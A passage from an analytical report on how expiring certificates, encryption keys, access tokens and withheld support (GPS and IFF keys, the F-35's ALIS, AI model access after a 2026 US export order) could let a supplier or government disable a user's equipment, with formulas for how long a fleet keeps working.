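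Foreign customers had contracts with Anthropic, which wanted to keep supplying the models, but the decision belonged to a government department with which they had no contract. To know whether the third condition holds, a user therefore has to find out who can give orders to the supplier. The answer is less clear in Nayara's case. Microsoft reportedly acted to comply with European sanctions, but Nayara argued that neither American nor Indian law required Microsoft to do so.

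Changing suppliers might not have helped Anthropic's foreign customers much if they needed the newest models. On 26 June OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners at the government's request, and the government cleared a broad launch only in July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that these steps amount to licensing in practice, although an executive order of 2 June disclaimed mandatory licensing. The think tank is a severe critic of the administration, but OpenAI's own announcement supports its account of GPT-5.6. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) pointed out that the government had still not published its framework for new models. It was therefore unclear whether the framework prevents companies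 from sharing models with foreign governments, which matters to any ally that plans to rely on them.

The June order is weaker evidence of how much harm a cut-off can do. Fable 5 had been available for three days, so few customers could have come to depend on it, and customers could go back to the older models they had been using the week before.

### Why doing nothing can be easier

Nayara and Anthropic both knew who had acted against them and had a specific action to dispute. Nayara had a contract in force, and its lawyers argued that the suspension breached that contract. If Microsoft had instead waited for the contract to end and declined to offer another, Nayara would have had to show that Microsoft owed it a new one, which is usually much harder.

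Letting a credential lapse also requires no order. To disable an ally's air defences by command, someone has to give the order and others have to carry it out, and any of them might object or tell a journalist. An official who wants a credential to lapse may only have to leave a request unanswered. Inaction can also blur responsibility, as it did in the American shutdown. Agencies closed because Congress and the president had not agreed on new funding before the old ran out, and each side blamed the other.

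A deliberate lapse can also pass for an oversight. Accidental lapses are common enough that a user whose credential expires overnight will reasonably suspect a clerical error first. That excuse doesn't last long, because a supplier can usually fix an accidental lapse within a week or two if it wants to. An authority that has known about a lapse for a month and done nothing is refusing to renew, whatever it calls the delay. But a few days of doubt could be enough if the crisis lasts only a few days.

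The need for renewal also puts the burden on the user, who must apply in time and satisfy whatever the authority asks for, including extra documents or new conditions. Anthropic was in a similar position once the June order made permission necessary. Lutnick's letter withdrawing the controls, which Reuters saw, listed what the company had agreed to. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*, this included working with the government on standards and releases for future models as well as the two in dispute. The government acted openly to gain this leverage, which an authority already has if its approval is needed every year.

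Psychologists have found that people often judge a harmful omission less harshly than an equally harmful act, a tendency known as omission bias. It is much less clear that governments judge one another this way, particularly after losing the use of their weapons.

How much political advantage withholding renewal has over actively disabling a system depends on how credentials are normally renewed. If an official has to approve each new credential, the official can withhold it by doing nothing. If a server issues new credentials automatically, somebody has to intervene to stop it, which requires an instruction and probably leaves a record. Because withholding renewal then takes a deliberate act, it loses most of its political advantage.

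Because the end date is fixed in advance, a careful user can also weaken the advantage by asking for renewal months early. The authority must then agree, refuse or noticeably fail to reply while the equipment still works.

Withholding renewal does not necessarily protect the authority's reputation either. Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) cites a technology industry source who said, after the June order, that foreign customers would hesitate to commit to American AI if they believed the government could disable their access. The source had an obvious interest in saying so and was talking about an open order. Still, a customer who suspects that a lapse was deliberate has much the same reason to buy elsewhere, even without proof.

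### Comparison with ammunition and spare parts

Withholding renewal works like an embargo, by cutting off a supply. Armies have always depended on suppliers, and a country that imports its shells can run out of them if a foreign government stops the deliveries. This raises the question of whether expiring credentials add anything new.

The clearest difference is that a certificate expires at a fixed time, while ammunition and parts run out through use. Commanders can make ammunition and parts last longer by firing less, resting vehicles or stripping some machines to repair others, but a certificate expires on schedule even if the equipment has never been used. Some ammunition also has a shelf life, but an army can fire an old shell and accept the risk that it fails. When software enforces the end date, the crew has no such choice unless the designer provided an override.

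A shortage of parts also takes machines out of service one at a time, which gives the army a chance to find another source or make copies. Machines whose credentials expire on the same date stop together, including the reserves in the warehouse. This is why SoftBank's two centres failed at once. If the credentials in a fleet expire on different dates, the losses come in stages and the effect is closer to that of an embargo.

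A supplier that stops selling shells loses the revenue and may have to store unsold stock. A credential costs almost nothing to issue, so a supplier that withholds one may lose little beyond any fee and some of its reputation. The supplier can also resume issuing credentials within minutes, which makes it practical to stop and restart renewal as negotiations proceed. An army can buy a ten-year reserve of shells, but it can build up a ten-year reserve of credentials only if the issuer agrees to provide them.

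Withholding a renewal can be less visible than withholding physical supplies, but the user may be able to predict its effect more precisely. Storekeepers can count their shells, while O2 did not know it depended on a certificate. Factory workers and shipping companies notice when deliveries stop, but only the two parties may know that a file never arrived. A user who can read the end dates knows exactly how much time is left, whereas nobody knows exactly how long a gearbox will last.

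These differences make expiry more sudden and cheaper to exploit than an embargo, but not always more harmful. Nayara's trouble with ships and storage tanks reduced its output, while losing its email apparently did not. A supplier that already controls an army's fuel and ammunition may have little need to withhold a certificate. The added dependence on certificates matters more to a country that makes its own shells and spare parts but still needs a foreign company's signature to run its equipment.

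## How long a fleet lasts after renewal stops

A system's endurance is how long it keeps working after losing its renewal authority. For a fleet of similar units, such as vehicles or radios, endurance depends mainly on how long each credential lasts and how often the units renew.

### The endurance formula

Suppose each credential lasts L days and each unit receives a new one every R days, where R is less than L. Suppose also that the same number of units renew every day.

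When the authority stops, a unit that has just renewed has L days left. A unit that was about to renew has a credential that is already R days old, so it has L − R days left. The other units fall evenly in between. The fleet therefore fails as follows:

- Before day L − R, every unit works.
- From day L − R to day L, failures rise in a straight line. The share of the fleet that has failed by day t is (t − (L − R)) / R.
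- Half the fleet has failed by day L − R/2, and all of it by day L.

Suppose renewal dates are spread evenly across the fleet. If certificates last 90 days and are renewed every 60, failures start 30 days after renewal stops, half the fleet is down at day 60, and all of it is down by day 90. In a fleet of 10,000, about 167 units fail each day between day 30 and day 90. The initial month without failures is long compared with a coup, but not with a war. If certificates last 6 days and are renewed every 3, failures start after day 3, half the fleet is down at day 4.5, and all of it is down by day 6.

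Both pairs of numbers follow current practice on the web. The digital rights group EFF makes Certbot, a program that renews website certificates automatically. Certbot renews a certificate when a third of its lifetime is left, or when half is left if the lifetime is under ten days.

The formula assumes that renewal dates are evenly spread, which is a simplification not based on data from any real fleet. It also assumes that every unit had renewed on time before the cut-off, that the software enforces the end date strictly, and that clocks are accurate. A grace period would delay every failure by its own length.

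Clock errors matter more as certificate lifetimes shrink. *RFC 8739*, an internet standard for very short-lived certificates by Sheffer, Lopez and colleagues, cites research on browsers whose clocks were more than a day slow. About 95 per cent of those clocks were no more than six or seven days behind. A delay of six or seven days adds little to the working life of a 90-day certificate, but it could double that of a six-day one.

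The L − R days before the first failure also protect the fleet against breakdowns at the issuer. On 8 May 2026 Let's Encrypt stopped issuing certificates altogether. Let's Encrypt's *2026.05.08 Gen Y Cross-Certified Subordinate CAs missing serverAuth EKU* (2026) explains that some of its intermediate certificates lacked a field that industry policy required. The halt lasted from 18:37 to 21:03 UTC, according to the status updates in Pingoru's *Let's Encrypt incident* (2026). A website that renews 30 days before expiry has a margin about 300 times as long as the halt. For a six-day certificate renewed at half its lifetime, the margin is still over 30 times as long.

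### Clustered dates and shared dates

In *RFC 9773*, Gable describes three common ways programs decide when to renew certificates, and warns that all of them can make requests bunch together. An army that puts 500 vehicles into service on the same day would have the same problem. The standard lets the certificate authority suggest a period in which to renew, and Gable recommends that each program pick a random time within it.

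Clustered renewal dates matter because a hostile authority can choose when to stop renewing. Suppose all 10,000 units in the first example renew on the same day. If the authority stops just before that day, the whole fleet fails about 30 days later, but if it stops just after, the fleet has nearly 90 days. The owner can therefore count on only L − R days, whatever the average.

An owner who expects trouble can improve on this by renewing every unit early, which gives the whole fleet close to L days. Gable's standard makes this easy when the authority cooperates. After the May halt, Let's Encrypt used it to tell holders of affected certificates to renew at once. An uncooperative authority could instead suggest late renewal dates, leaving the fleet less time when a dispute began. The standard is not meant for that, and owners can avoid the risk by setting their own renewal dates.

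A fleet fails sooner if each unit needs several credentials. Suppose each unit needs three, with independent renewal dates, and stops if any one of them lapses. At day 60 of the first example, each credential has a one in two chance of still being valid, so only one unit in eight still works (½ × ½ × ½). Half the fleet is down by about day 42 instead of day 60. If each unit renews its three credentials together, they also expire together, and half the fleet still works at day 60.

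If every unit shares one hard-coded expiry date, the fleet fails all at once instead of gradually, as Ericsson's switches did, even if the owner has staggered the other renewals. A certificate authority's own certificate, higher up the chain, can have the same effect. If it expires on day 40 of the first example, when a sixth of the fleet has already failed, the other five sixths fail that day.

### Lifetimes in use

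The maximum lifetime of web certificates is becoming much shorter. The first version of the CA/Browser Forum's rules allowed 60 months, and by early 2026 the limit was 398 days. The Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements* cut this to 200 days on 15 March 2026, and will cut it to 100 days on 15 March 2027 and 47 days on 15 March 2029. Hicks's guide *47-Day TLS Certificates*, last updated on 9 November 2026, gives the same schedule.

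Let's Encrypt is ahead of the schedule. Its default certificate lifetime will fall from 90 to 64 days on 10 February 2027 (Let's Encrypt, *64-Day Certificate Lifetimes Coming Feb 2027*, 2026) and to 45 days on 16 February 2028 (Let's Encrypt, *Decreasing Certificate Lifetimes to 45 Days*). Users have been able to choose 45-day certificates since May 2026, and they can also choose the 160-hour certificates that McPherrin announced.

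The table gives the endurance formula's results for these lifetimes, in days after the cut-off. The figures assume that holders renew after two thirds of the lifetime, as Let's Encrypt recommends, or after half of it for the 160-hour certificates.

| Lifetime | Where it applies | First failures | Half failed | All failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 398 days | Web maximum until March 2026 | 133 | 265 | 398 |
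| 200 days | Web maximum now | 67 | 133 | 200 |
| 90 days | Let's Encrypt default now | 30 | 60 | 90 |
| 64 days | Let's Encrypt default from February 2027 | 21 | 43 | 64 |
| 47 days | Web maximum from March 2029 | 16 | 31 | 47 |
| 160 hours | Let's Encrypt option | 3.3 | 5 | 6.7 |

For some certificates, Sheffer and colleagues suggest even shorter lifetimes of 24 to 72 hours. Their standard also provides a way to stop renewal deliberately. A website owner can let another company, such as one that delivers the site's pages from servers around the world, use a certificate in the website's name. The owner can end the arrangement by telling the certificate authority to stop renewing the certificate. The authority must refuse any request to revoke these certificates, because expiry replaces revocation.

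Even this method takes time. The authority has to publish each new certificate by the time the current one is halfway through its life, so the other company may already hold the next certificate when the owner cancels. If the authority publishes 72-hour certificates exactly then, the company has between 36 and 108 hours left after the owner cancels.

The issuer usually sets a certificate's lifetime, and the holder chooses how often to renew. If the renewal interval is longer than the lifetime, units can fail even if the issuer never stops renewing. Let's Encrypt warns that renewing every 60 days will no longer be enough once certificates last 45 days. A holder who kept to the 60-day schedule would have no valid certificate for the last 15 days of each cycle. In a fleet with evenly spread renewals, a quarter of the units would be down at any time.

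An authority can also shorten the time a fleet would last by issuing credentials with shorter lifetimes, without refusing any renewals. This takes time because older credentials remain valid. Let's Encrypt expects its last 90-day certificate to expire on 11 May 2027, three months after it switches to shorter ones. An authority that wanted to be able to disable a fleet within a week would have to start shortening lifetimes well before a crisis, and an attentive owner would notice the new expiry dates.

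Some issuers let customers choose how long a certificate lasts. Helme reports in *Blink and you'll miss them* that Google Trust Services lets users request a specific number of days. An army with its own certificate authority can also choose. Frequent renewal has proved practical on the web, where machines are nearly always online, but military equipment can't be assumed to be.

### Contact and capture

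A longer certificate lifetime lets units work longer after they lose contact with the authority, but it also gives an enemy more time to use a captured unit. The endurance formula shows when a fleet can tolerate lost contact and still limit enemy use.

Suppose a unit must be able to work for D days out of contact. In the worst case, it loses contact just before it is due to renew, when its credential has L − R days left, so L − R must be at least D.

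Suppose a captured unit must stop working within C days of capture. In the worst case, the enemy captures it just after it has renewed, with L days left, so L must not exceed C.

The first requirement means that L must be at least D + R, and the second means that L must be at most C, so a suitable lifetime exists only if D + R is at most C.

Take a patrol vessel that must work for 45 days out of contact and must not stay usable for more than 60 days after capture. If it normally renews every 15 days, a 60-day lifetime meets both requirements exactly. A vessel that must work for 90 days out of contact but become useless within 30 days of capture cannot meet both. Renewing every day, or every hour, would not help, because D alone is already larger than C. (All these values of D and C are illustrative.)

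A credential works equally well for a loyal crew that has lost contact and for an enemy that has captured the vessel, and the authority hears from neither. *PKI Scalability Issues* described a similar tradeoff for a daily proof that a certificate is still valid. A thief who steals the proof and the key can use them only briefly, but the legitimate user has to go online often enough to fetch new proofs.

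The calculation also assumes that the authority learns of a capture immediately. If the authority takes N days to find out, it may renew the captured unit's credential in the meantime, and the condition becomes D + R + N ≤ C. The patrol vessel's schedule has no margin for a delay, so a five-day delay would require it to renew every 10 days and use a credential with a 55-day lifetime.

The authority could instead give every unit a long-lived certificate and revoke only those of captured units, but units out of contact would miss the revocation. *V'CER* (Koisser, Tsudik and colleagues, 2022) addresses this problem in networks of satellites and small devices that often miss updates. When two devices meet, they compare their information about revoked certificates, and the device with the more current information updates the other. In simulations, this cut the number of devices that had to request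 fresh information from the authority by over 93 per cent. The researchers also ran a prototype on a European Space Agency satellite.

This could relax the limit on L for a network in which units meet often. It would be less dependable in a war, because Koisser and colleagues assume that an attacker cannot block all communication in the network at once. It also protects only against a captured unit that tries to pass as a friendly one. Other units' refusal to trust a captured weapon does not stop the enemy from firing it, so where that is the danger, the weapon's own credential still has to expire.

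The other approach is to make contact easier. *Atlas* lets devices with intermittent connections renew through gateways, which forward their requests to the manufacturer's servers. A gateway on a supply ship could reduce the time the patrol vessel spends out of contact. But it would not protect against withheld renewal, since the authority could also refuse forwarded requests.

An authority that wants short lifetimes so it can disable the fleet quickly can therefore give a credible security reason for them. An owner should ask what value of C the authority assumes and whether the risk of capture justifies it.

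### Replacement time

Whether the user can find a substitute in time depends partly on how many units it needs. A user that needs a share q of its fleet has enough working units until day L − qR. With L = 90 and R = 60, an army that needs 80 per cent of its radios has enough until day 42. If new radios take 35 days to arrive, the cut-off does little harm beyond the cost of buying them. If they take 120 days, the army is short of radios for 78 days, unless it can manage with fewer.

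Six-day certificates are tolerable on the web because website owners can replace them quickly. The CA/Browser Forum's rules require certificate authorities to revoke certain certificates within 24 hours. According to the Forum's 2025 ballot, holders should therefore be able to replace any certificate in that time, though many don't manage it. Still, a well-run website that loses its issuer has at least three days to find another, and may need only one day. The same certificates would be dangerous in a weapon that accepts only its manufacturer's signature, because the owner might need months to replace the software that checks the signature.

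An even spread of renewal dates helps when replacement is gradual, as it usually is. Suppose the army can convert 100 of its 10,000 radios a day to work without the supplier, starting on day 10 and taking those that expire soonest first. In the first example, conversions keep ahead of failures until day 60. A shortage then grows to 2,000 radios at day 90 and disappears by day 110. If all the radios instead expired together on day 60, the army would at once lose the 5,000 it had not yet converted. With L = 6 and R = 3, it would have no working radios by day 6, four days before the first conversion.

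This example assumes that the army starts preparing on the day of the cut-off. It could, because renewals begin to fail that day, a month before any radio stops working. But somebody would have to act on that warning, and nobody did at Lucidworks.

### Accidental lapses

More frequent renewal also creates more chances for a unit to lapse by accident. A fleet of 10,000 units that renew every 60 days makes about 61,000 renewals a year. If one in 100,000 fails and nobody corrects it before the credential expires, the fleet has about 0.6 accidental lapses a year, or roughly one every 20 months. If the units renew every 3 days, they make about 1.2 million renewals a year, and the same failure rate produces about 12 lapses.

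In practice the rate would probably be higher with three-day renewals, because they leave less time to notice and repair a fault. Let's Encrypt recommends its six-day certificates only to users who fully trust their automation.

The one in 100,000 is a round number chosen to illustrate the calculation, and it may be far too optimistic. *No domain left behind* (2016) followed websites that used Let's Encrypt and found that more than 70 per cent were still renewing after a year. Most of the others may have closed or changed issuer, but the data do not distinguish them from sites whose automation broke. If even one in a hundred of the sites that stopped renewing did so by accident, a fleet with the same record could have up to 30 lapses a year instead of 0.6. A centrally managed military fleet ought to do better than a random collection of websites, though O2 shows that competent management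 does not always prevent lapses.

The estimate also assumes that units lapse independently. One faulty update to the renewal software could block renewal for thousands of units at once, and an average rate for individual units does not reflect that risk.

Even so, a low accident rate would help an owner recognise a cut-off. If the authority stopped renewing the 10,000 units in the first example, about 167 renewals would fail on the first day. Separate accidents at the assumed rate would take more than 270 years to cause that many lapses. The owner could conclude within a day that the failures had a common cause, but not that anyone intended them. During the Let's Encrypt halt in May 2026, for example, every renewal failed because of a missing field.

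## Expiring keys and support links in today's weapons

Armed forces already use radios, navigation receivers and identification equipment with secret keys that they must replace regularly, often on shorter schedules than website certificates and in some cases every day. Other weapons have no known expiry date but need a steady supply of data, software and parts from the country that made them. The best-known example is the American F-35 fighter, and officials, auditors and journalists disagree about what would happen to it if that supply stopped.

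### Why military keys expire

NIST's *Cryptoperiod* defines a cryptoperiod as the "time span during which a specific key is authorized for use". Armed forces set their own cryptoperiods, because NIST's general guidance on keys does not apply to national security systems unless the officials in charge of those systems approve it.

Certificates rely on pairs of keys, but many military systems use a shared key, which is the same secret number stored in every radio in a group. An enemy who captures one radio can read the whole group's messages. If the group changes its key daily, the enemy gets about a day's messages, unless the radio also held the keys for later days.

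Unlike a certificate, which lapses only where software checks its end date, a shared key can become useless simply because everyone else has moved on to the next one. A radio with yesterday's key still encrypts, but radios with today's key can't decrypt its messages. Setting the clock back, which rescued some Chromecasts, would not help. Units that stop receiving new keys at the same time may be able to keep using the old one among themselves, if their equipment allows it. An army in that position would lose contact with its allies before its own units lost contact with each other.

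The whole group changes keys at the same moment, so the endurance formula's assumption of evenly spread renewal dates does not hold. If every unit holds ten days of keys, the whole force works normally for ten days and then stops together. The renewal authority decides how many future keys to hand out and has a security reason to keep the number small.

### Satellite navigation

The US military operates the GPS satellites, which broadcast an open signal for everyone and encrypted signals for authorised military users. The encrypted signals are harder to jam or spoof (imitate with false signals). GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported in 2024 that GPS is the main source of position, navigation and timing information for American forces and their partners.

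Inside GNSS's *The Empty Field that Wasn’t* explains that a military receiver needs a current key to use the encrypted signal and falls back to the open signal without one. Some kinds of key last only a day. For most of the system's history, somebody had to carry each new key to each receiver. The keys travelled through the secure couriers of the National Security Agency (NSA), which is responsible for protecting American military communications. A unit that missed a delivery lost the encrypted signal until somebody could reach it. Those lapses show that an expired key can degrade military equipment in service, but they happened because delivery was difficult, not because anyone decided to refuse a key.

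The US military now also delivers keys through the satellites. A receiver that is switched on and already holds a valid key can pick up the next one in encrypted form. This helps units that couriers cannot reach, but they remain just as dependent on the government that issues the keys.

Every GPS satellite also publicly broadcasts a short message field, and the article analyzes 12.16 million copies of it recorded from 2007 to early 2026. The official specification reserves the field for text, but nearly all of the contents looked statistically random, as encrypted data would. On 26 May 2011, all 31 working satellites switched to the same placeholder within a few hours, about two months after the date a US Air Force briefing gives for the start of continuous key delivery by satellite. From 2012 to 2021, a typical message lasted 23 hours before another replaced it.

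The researchers conclude that the field carries military keys. The timing makes this plausible, but they could not decrypt the messages to confirm it. Since May 2022 the messages have changed much less often, and by early 2026 each lasted almost a week. The military may have made each key valid for longer, which would let receivers work longer after a cut-off, or it may have moved key delivery to M-code, a newer military signal that is harder to jam. The first satellite able to broadcast M-code was launched in 2005, but GAO found that delays to ground equipment and receivers were still preventing widespread use in 2024. The evidence for daily key replacement is therefore stronger for the 2010s than for today.

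A lapsed key matters more when an enemy is jamming satellite signals. Without jamming, the open signal is good enough for most purposes, and a truck or ship navigates as before. Near a jammer, the same vehicle may lose satellite navigation altogether and have to rely on maps, landmarks or instruments that track its own movement.

An ally cut off from the keys would be falling back on the open signal, which the government withholding the keys could also block locally. According to an older report from the National Academies, the American military can jam the open signal in an area while continuing to use its own encrypted one. Jamming is overt and affects everyone nearby, however, so it would be less discreet than withholding keys.

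### Identification of friend or foe

Military aircraft carry identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment. A radar station, warship or other aircraft sends an encrypted challenge, and a device on the challenged aircraft returns a valid reply if it holds the right key. A valid reply is strong evidence that the aircraft is friendly. If there is no reply, the aircraft could be hostile, civilian, or friendly with faulty equipment, and air defence crews have to judge by its course, speed and height.

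The NSA is responsible for the encryption and keys in American systems. Aircraft from different countries can recognise one another this way only if they hold matching keys, so an air force that flies alongside the Americans needs keys from a common supply. If its equipment accepts keys that the air force makes itself, its missile batteries could still recognise its aircraft, but allied batteries could not.

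An aircraft whose key has lapsed can still take off, use its radar, fire its weapons and answer the unencrypted queries that air traffic controllers use. But it cannot prove to its own side that it is friendly, so commanders might keep it away from friendly missile batteries or ground it. If a battery's keys lapse instead, its crew can no longer confirm any aircraft as friendly.

Allied forces may shoot down an aircraft that doesn't reply to their identification friend or foe (IFF) signals. In March 2003, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. A British inquiry concluded that the Tornado's IFF equipment had probably failed, and it also found faults in how the battery classified and engaged targets. As far as anyone knows, no key had expired, but an expired key would also have prevented the Tornado from replying.

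The danger also limits the use of IFF keys to pressure an ally. If the two countries are fighting in the same airspace, the country that withholds the keys fills its own radar screens with aircraft it cannot identify. The threat is more credible against an ally fighting alone, but such an ally has less need for shared keys.

### The F-35 and the 30-day figure

The F-35 depends on a ground-based computer network called the Autonomic Logistics Information System (ALIS). Squadrons use it to plan missions, record maintenance and order spare parts. A replacement called ODIN is on the way, but *F-35 Lightning II*, a review by the Pentagon's test office (DOT&E) covering the year to September 2025, still described ALIS as the system in use.

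In 2016, each squadron had its own ALIS server, which sent data to a national server, which in turn sent data to a single global server. DOT&E's *Assessment of Post-IOT&E F-35 Block 4 Operational Testing* explains that squadrons regularly use ALIS to prepare flights, and that it works fully only when the three layers of servers can exchange data.

People often say that an F-35 can operate for only 30 days without a connection to ALIS. The figure became prominent in an argument about accidental failure. GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2016) reported that ALIS had no backup if the American national server or the global server failed, and that such a failure "could take the entire F-35 fleet offline". General Christopher Bogdan, who ran the program, denied that losing the connection could ground the fleet.

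Defense News' *Could Connectivity Failure Ground F-35* (2016) gives two versions of the 30-day figure. Dave Scott of Lockheed Martin, which makes the aircraft and its logistics system, ALIS, said a squadron's server could work independently and store data for about 30 days before connecting to the national server and uploading it. The Pentagon told GAO that the fleet should be able to operate for up to 30 days while maintenance crews tracked their work offline.

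Both versions describe how long squadrons can manage with a growing backlog of records. Neither describes a permission that runs out, like a software license's 30-day grace period, after which the program may refuse to start. According to the program office, losing ALIS would, at worst, force crews to manage maintenance and daily operations by hand, as they do with older jets. General Ellen Pawlikowski, who was responsible for equipping the US Air Force, compared ALIS to a laptop that works without the internet until its owner needs to send something. She said crews could fuel the aircraft and replace parts without ALIS, but would eventually have to report the replacement so that the supply chain could provide another part.

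The watchdog group POGO was unimpressed. Its *F-35 Chief* cited Bogdan's description of ALIS a year earlier as "the brains and blood" of operating the aircraft. The two statements are compatible, since a system can be essential for running a fleet over several years without being needed for any one flight. Still, the program office had an interest in playing down the auditors' warning, and it gave them an expectation rather than the result of a 30-day trial.

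Crews can also track parts by hand, but it takes a lot of labour. Some F-35 parts have a fixed service life, and crews must replace them on time to fly safely. ALIS tracked these parts so poorly that maintenance crews at Eglin Air Force Base told GAO they spent an average of 13 hours a day tracking them outside the system. GAO (2020) found that missing or inaccurate data sometimes led ALIS to ground aircraft that were ready to fly. In peacetime, such an aircraft may stay on the ground until its records are complete, but in a war a commander might well accept the risk and fly it.

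### The kill switch dispute

Worries about a deliberate cut-off grew in March 2025, after the United States abruptly stopped military aid and intelligence support to Ukraine. Newspapers in several European countries asked whether Washington could remotely disable those countries' F-35s. TWZ's *You Don’t Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s* quotes two buyers' replies. General Frederik Vansina, Belgium's chief of defence, said on 5 March that his country had no indication that this was possible. Two days later, the Swiss defence department went further, saying that nobody could block the aircraft by interfering with its electronics from outside and that Switzerland needed no one's consent to use its weapons in its own defence.

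On 18 March the F-35 Joint Program Office, which runs the program for the Pentagon, also denied that the aircraft had a kill switch. "There is no kill switch," it said in a statement quoted in Lockheed Martin's *There Is No Kill Switch*, adding that agreements ensured all operators had what they needed to maintain and fly their aircraft. Breaking Defense (2025) noted that two allies, Portugal and Canada, had by then said publicly that they were reconsidering which fighters to buy. Gizmodo's *The Pentagon Denies the F-35 Has a Kill Switch* pointed out that neither had mentioned a kill switch. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, spoke of the "geopolitical environment".

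No public evidence contradicts the denial, but it covers only a command that would disable the jets. It does not rule out the United States ending its support for them. TWZ asked the program office about American procedures for disconnecting a country and received a general statement about partnership and established agreements. The Swiss department conceded that complete independence from foreign manufacturers did not exist and was not realistic.

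TWZ argues that a fleet without American support would "quickly start to become unusable". It does not say how quickly, and the answer is probably different for each kind of support:

- **Mission data.** Before a flight, crews load files with information about enemy air defences and other threats, which help the pilot to avoid detection. American facilities produce these files for most foreign operators, and American policy bars those operators from running independent tests outside the continental United States. Old files would still load, presumably, but would become less accurate as an enemy moved or changed its radars. Against an enemy that adapts quickly, this could matter within weeks.
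- **Software updates.** Losing these would hurt more slowly. DOT&E reported that the program delivered no new combat capability at all in the year to September 2025. The latest version released for most of the fleet dated from May 2022, and its successor was more than two years late. An operator cut off for that year would have missed few improvements.
- **Spare parts and repairs.** Many electronic components are sealed, and operators have to send them to approved facilities for repair. Even the US military suffers from shortages of parts. A cut-off air force could take parts from some jets to keep others flying, so its fleet would shrink gradually.

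In February 2026, Gijs Tuinman, the Dutch state secretary for defence, said that the F-35 would still be better than other fighters without updates, and that its users could "jailbreak" it like an iPhone, meaning remove the maker's restrictions on its software. The Aviationist's *Dutch Defence Secretary Boldly Claims F-35 Software Could Be ‘Jailbroken’* (2026) noted that outsiders cannot verify this. Even if he is right, changing the software would not supply spare parts or current information about enemy radars. TechSpot quotes him as saying that the Americans also depend on Europe because the British make the engines. In fact, the American company Pratt & Whitney makes the engine for every version of the jet, though European firms make other parts.

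Israel negotiated the right to operate its F-35s outside ALIS, install its own software and carry out its own major maintenance, although it still needs parts from abroad. American control over most other fleets therefore depends partly on contract terms. Turkey lost its place in the F-35 program in 2019 after it bought Russian air defence missiles, and the United States refused to deliver aircraft and parts that Turkey had already paid for. This shows that the United States will exclude an ally, but not how long a working fleet would last after being cut off, because Turkey had no F-35s in service at home.

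### Hard stops and slow losses

The five conditions for withheld renewal separate these dependencies fairly clearly.

| What the user needs | What happens if it stops arriving | What still works | Does it allow withheld renewal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keys for encrypted GPS | Receivers lose the encrypted signal when their last key lapses | The vehicle or weapon, with the open signal | Yes, for this function |
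| Shared IFF keys | Aircraft can no longer prove to allies that they are friendly | Flight, radar and weapons | Yes, for this function |
| Connection to ALIS or ODIN | Records pile up and parts orders stop | Flight, with records kept by hand | No, on public evidence |
| F-35 mission data and software | Existing versions go out of date | Flight, at growing risk | No, performance declines |
| F-35 parts and repairs | Jets drop out as components fail | A shrinking share of the fleet | No, it works like an embargo |

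The GPS keys come closest to meeting all five conditions. They expire at a set time, and a single government controls the supply and can withhold it. A user could not quickly replace the encrypted signal, because the satellites belong to the United States. Whether losing the signal matters enough depends on jamming. IFF keys are similar for a country that fights alongside American forces, but less so for one that can make keys for its own use. Refusing to renew either kind of key would not stop the weapon itself.

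The F-35's other needs meet some of the conditions. Most operators cannot get mission data or major repairs elsewhere, and Justin Bronk of the British defence institute RUSI estimated that Britain would need a decade to build a credible force without the F-35. But no public evidence shows that the aircraft enforces an expiry date or a periodic check, the condition that distinguishes withheld renewal from an embargo. Bronk also doubted that mission data and ALIS should be the main worry for a country that also relies on the United States for its targeting, communications and munitions.

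This conclusion is less certain than the one about GPS keys, because the F-35's software is secret. O2's engineers ran their own network and did not know about the certificate inside it, so a buyer that has "no indication" of a hidden date cannot rule one out. Switzerland's flat denial deserves no more weight, since it had not yet received any of its jets. One reason to doubt that there is a hidden date is that American forces fly the same aircraft, and a date in the shared software would ground their jets too. A deliberate lapse aimed at one ally would therefore need credentials specific to that country.

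An F-35 operator that lost all American support would probably notice the lack of new encryption keys first. Its jets presumably use the same kinds of encrypted navigation and identification as other aircraft that fly with American forces. Those functions would stop when the last stored keys expired, perhaps within days or weeks. The jets could still take off, but the number still able to fly a year later would depend mostly on spare parts.

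## Which parts of a military AI system could be made to expire

Today's weapons already depend on keys, data and spare parts, and an AI model adds more dependencies. Suppose an army uses a large model at its command posts to search drone video, and smaller models on the drones to recognise vehicles. Five parts of that system could fail or become outdated if something they depend on were not renewed.

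| Part | What could lapse | Who would renew it | What the unit would do | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model reached over a network | Account, access token or contract | The AI company, if its government permits | Lose the model, keep everything else | Documented for civilian users, inferred for armies |
| Model copied onto the army's own computers | A license file, if the supplier added one | The supplier | Carry on, unless the software checks a license | Inferred |
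| Chips | A license to compute | A regulator | Stop computing | Published designs |
| Certificates between drones and command posts | The certificates | The army or the manufacturer | Lose contact, perhaps carry on alone | Inferred from civilian devices |
| Signatures on software and mission data | The supplier's signing certificate, or its willingness to sign | The supplier | Carry on with older versions | Documented for PCs, inferred for weapons |

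The inferred entries assume that military systems behave like comparable civilian ones, and the designers of a particular weapon may have chosen otherwise.

### Models, certificates and signatures

A model reached over a network runs on the supplier's computers. Each request from the army's software carries an access token, a short piece of data showing that the account may use the model. Tokens often last about an hour, and the software then fetches another automatically, so a supplier could cut the army off within that time by refusing to issue new ones. A contract ends unless both sides agree to extend it. A government can also interrupt the service when the supplier wants to continue, as the June 2026 order against Anthropic showed.

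Losing access to a remote model would probably affect a drone less than a command post. Jamming can cut a drone's link at any time, so a sensible designer gives it a way to keep working without the model. A command post with a dependable connection may have no substitute for the model, and its staff would have to go back to watching the video themselves.

A model copied onto the army's own computers is a file of numbers that cannot expire by itself. The supplier can make it expire only by adding a check outside the file, such as a program that loads the model only with a valid license. Without such a check, the copy works for as long as the computers do, although it falls behind newer models. One issue in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was whether a supplier keeps any means of stopping a deployed model.

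Certificates let a drone and a command post confirm that neither is talking to an enemy. If the drone's certificate lapses, the command post will normally refuse the connection, but the drone's motors, cameras and on-board model keep working. The designer decides whether it then flies home, lands or continues with its last orders. A drone that can navigate with on-board AI remains useful without a pilot after the lapse, but it is also more dangerous because nobody can call it back. An army that runs its own certificate authority can renew these certificates itself, unless the drones accept only certificates issued under the manufacturer's root certificate.

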